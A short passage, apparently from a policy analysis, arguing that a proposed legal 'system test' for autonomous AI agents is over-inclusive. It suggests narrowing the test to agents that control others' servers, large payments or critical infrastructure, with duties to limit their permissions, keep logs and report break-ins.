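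The system test is by far the most over-inclusive part of the last two combinations. Many harmless programs, such as an agent that reorders printer paper, act without approval and can change something outside their own workspace. Lawmakers could limit the test to agents that control other organisations' servers, large payments or critical infrastructure, and require the builders of those agents only to limit the agents' permissions, keep logs and report break-ins. The twelve-person firm could do all of that without knowing how Moonshot trained Kimi K3.
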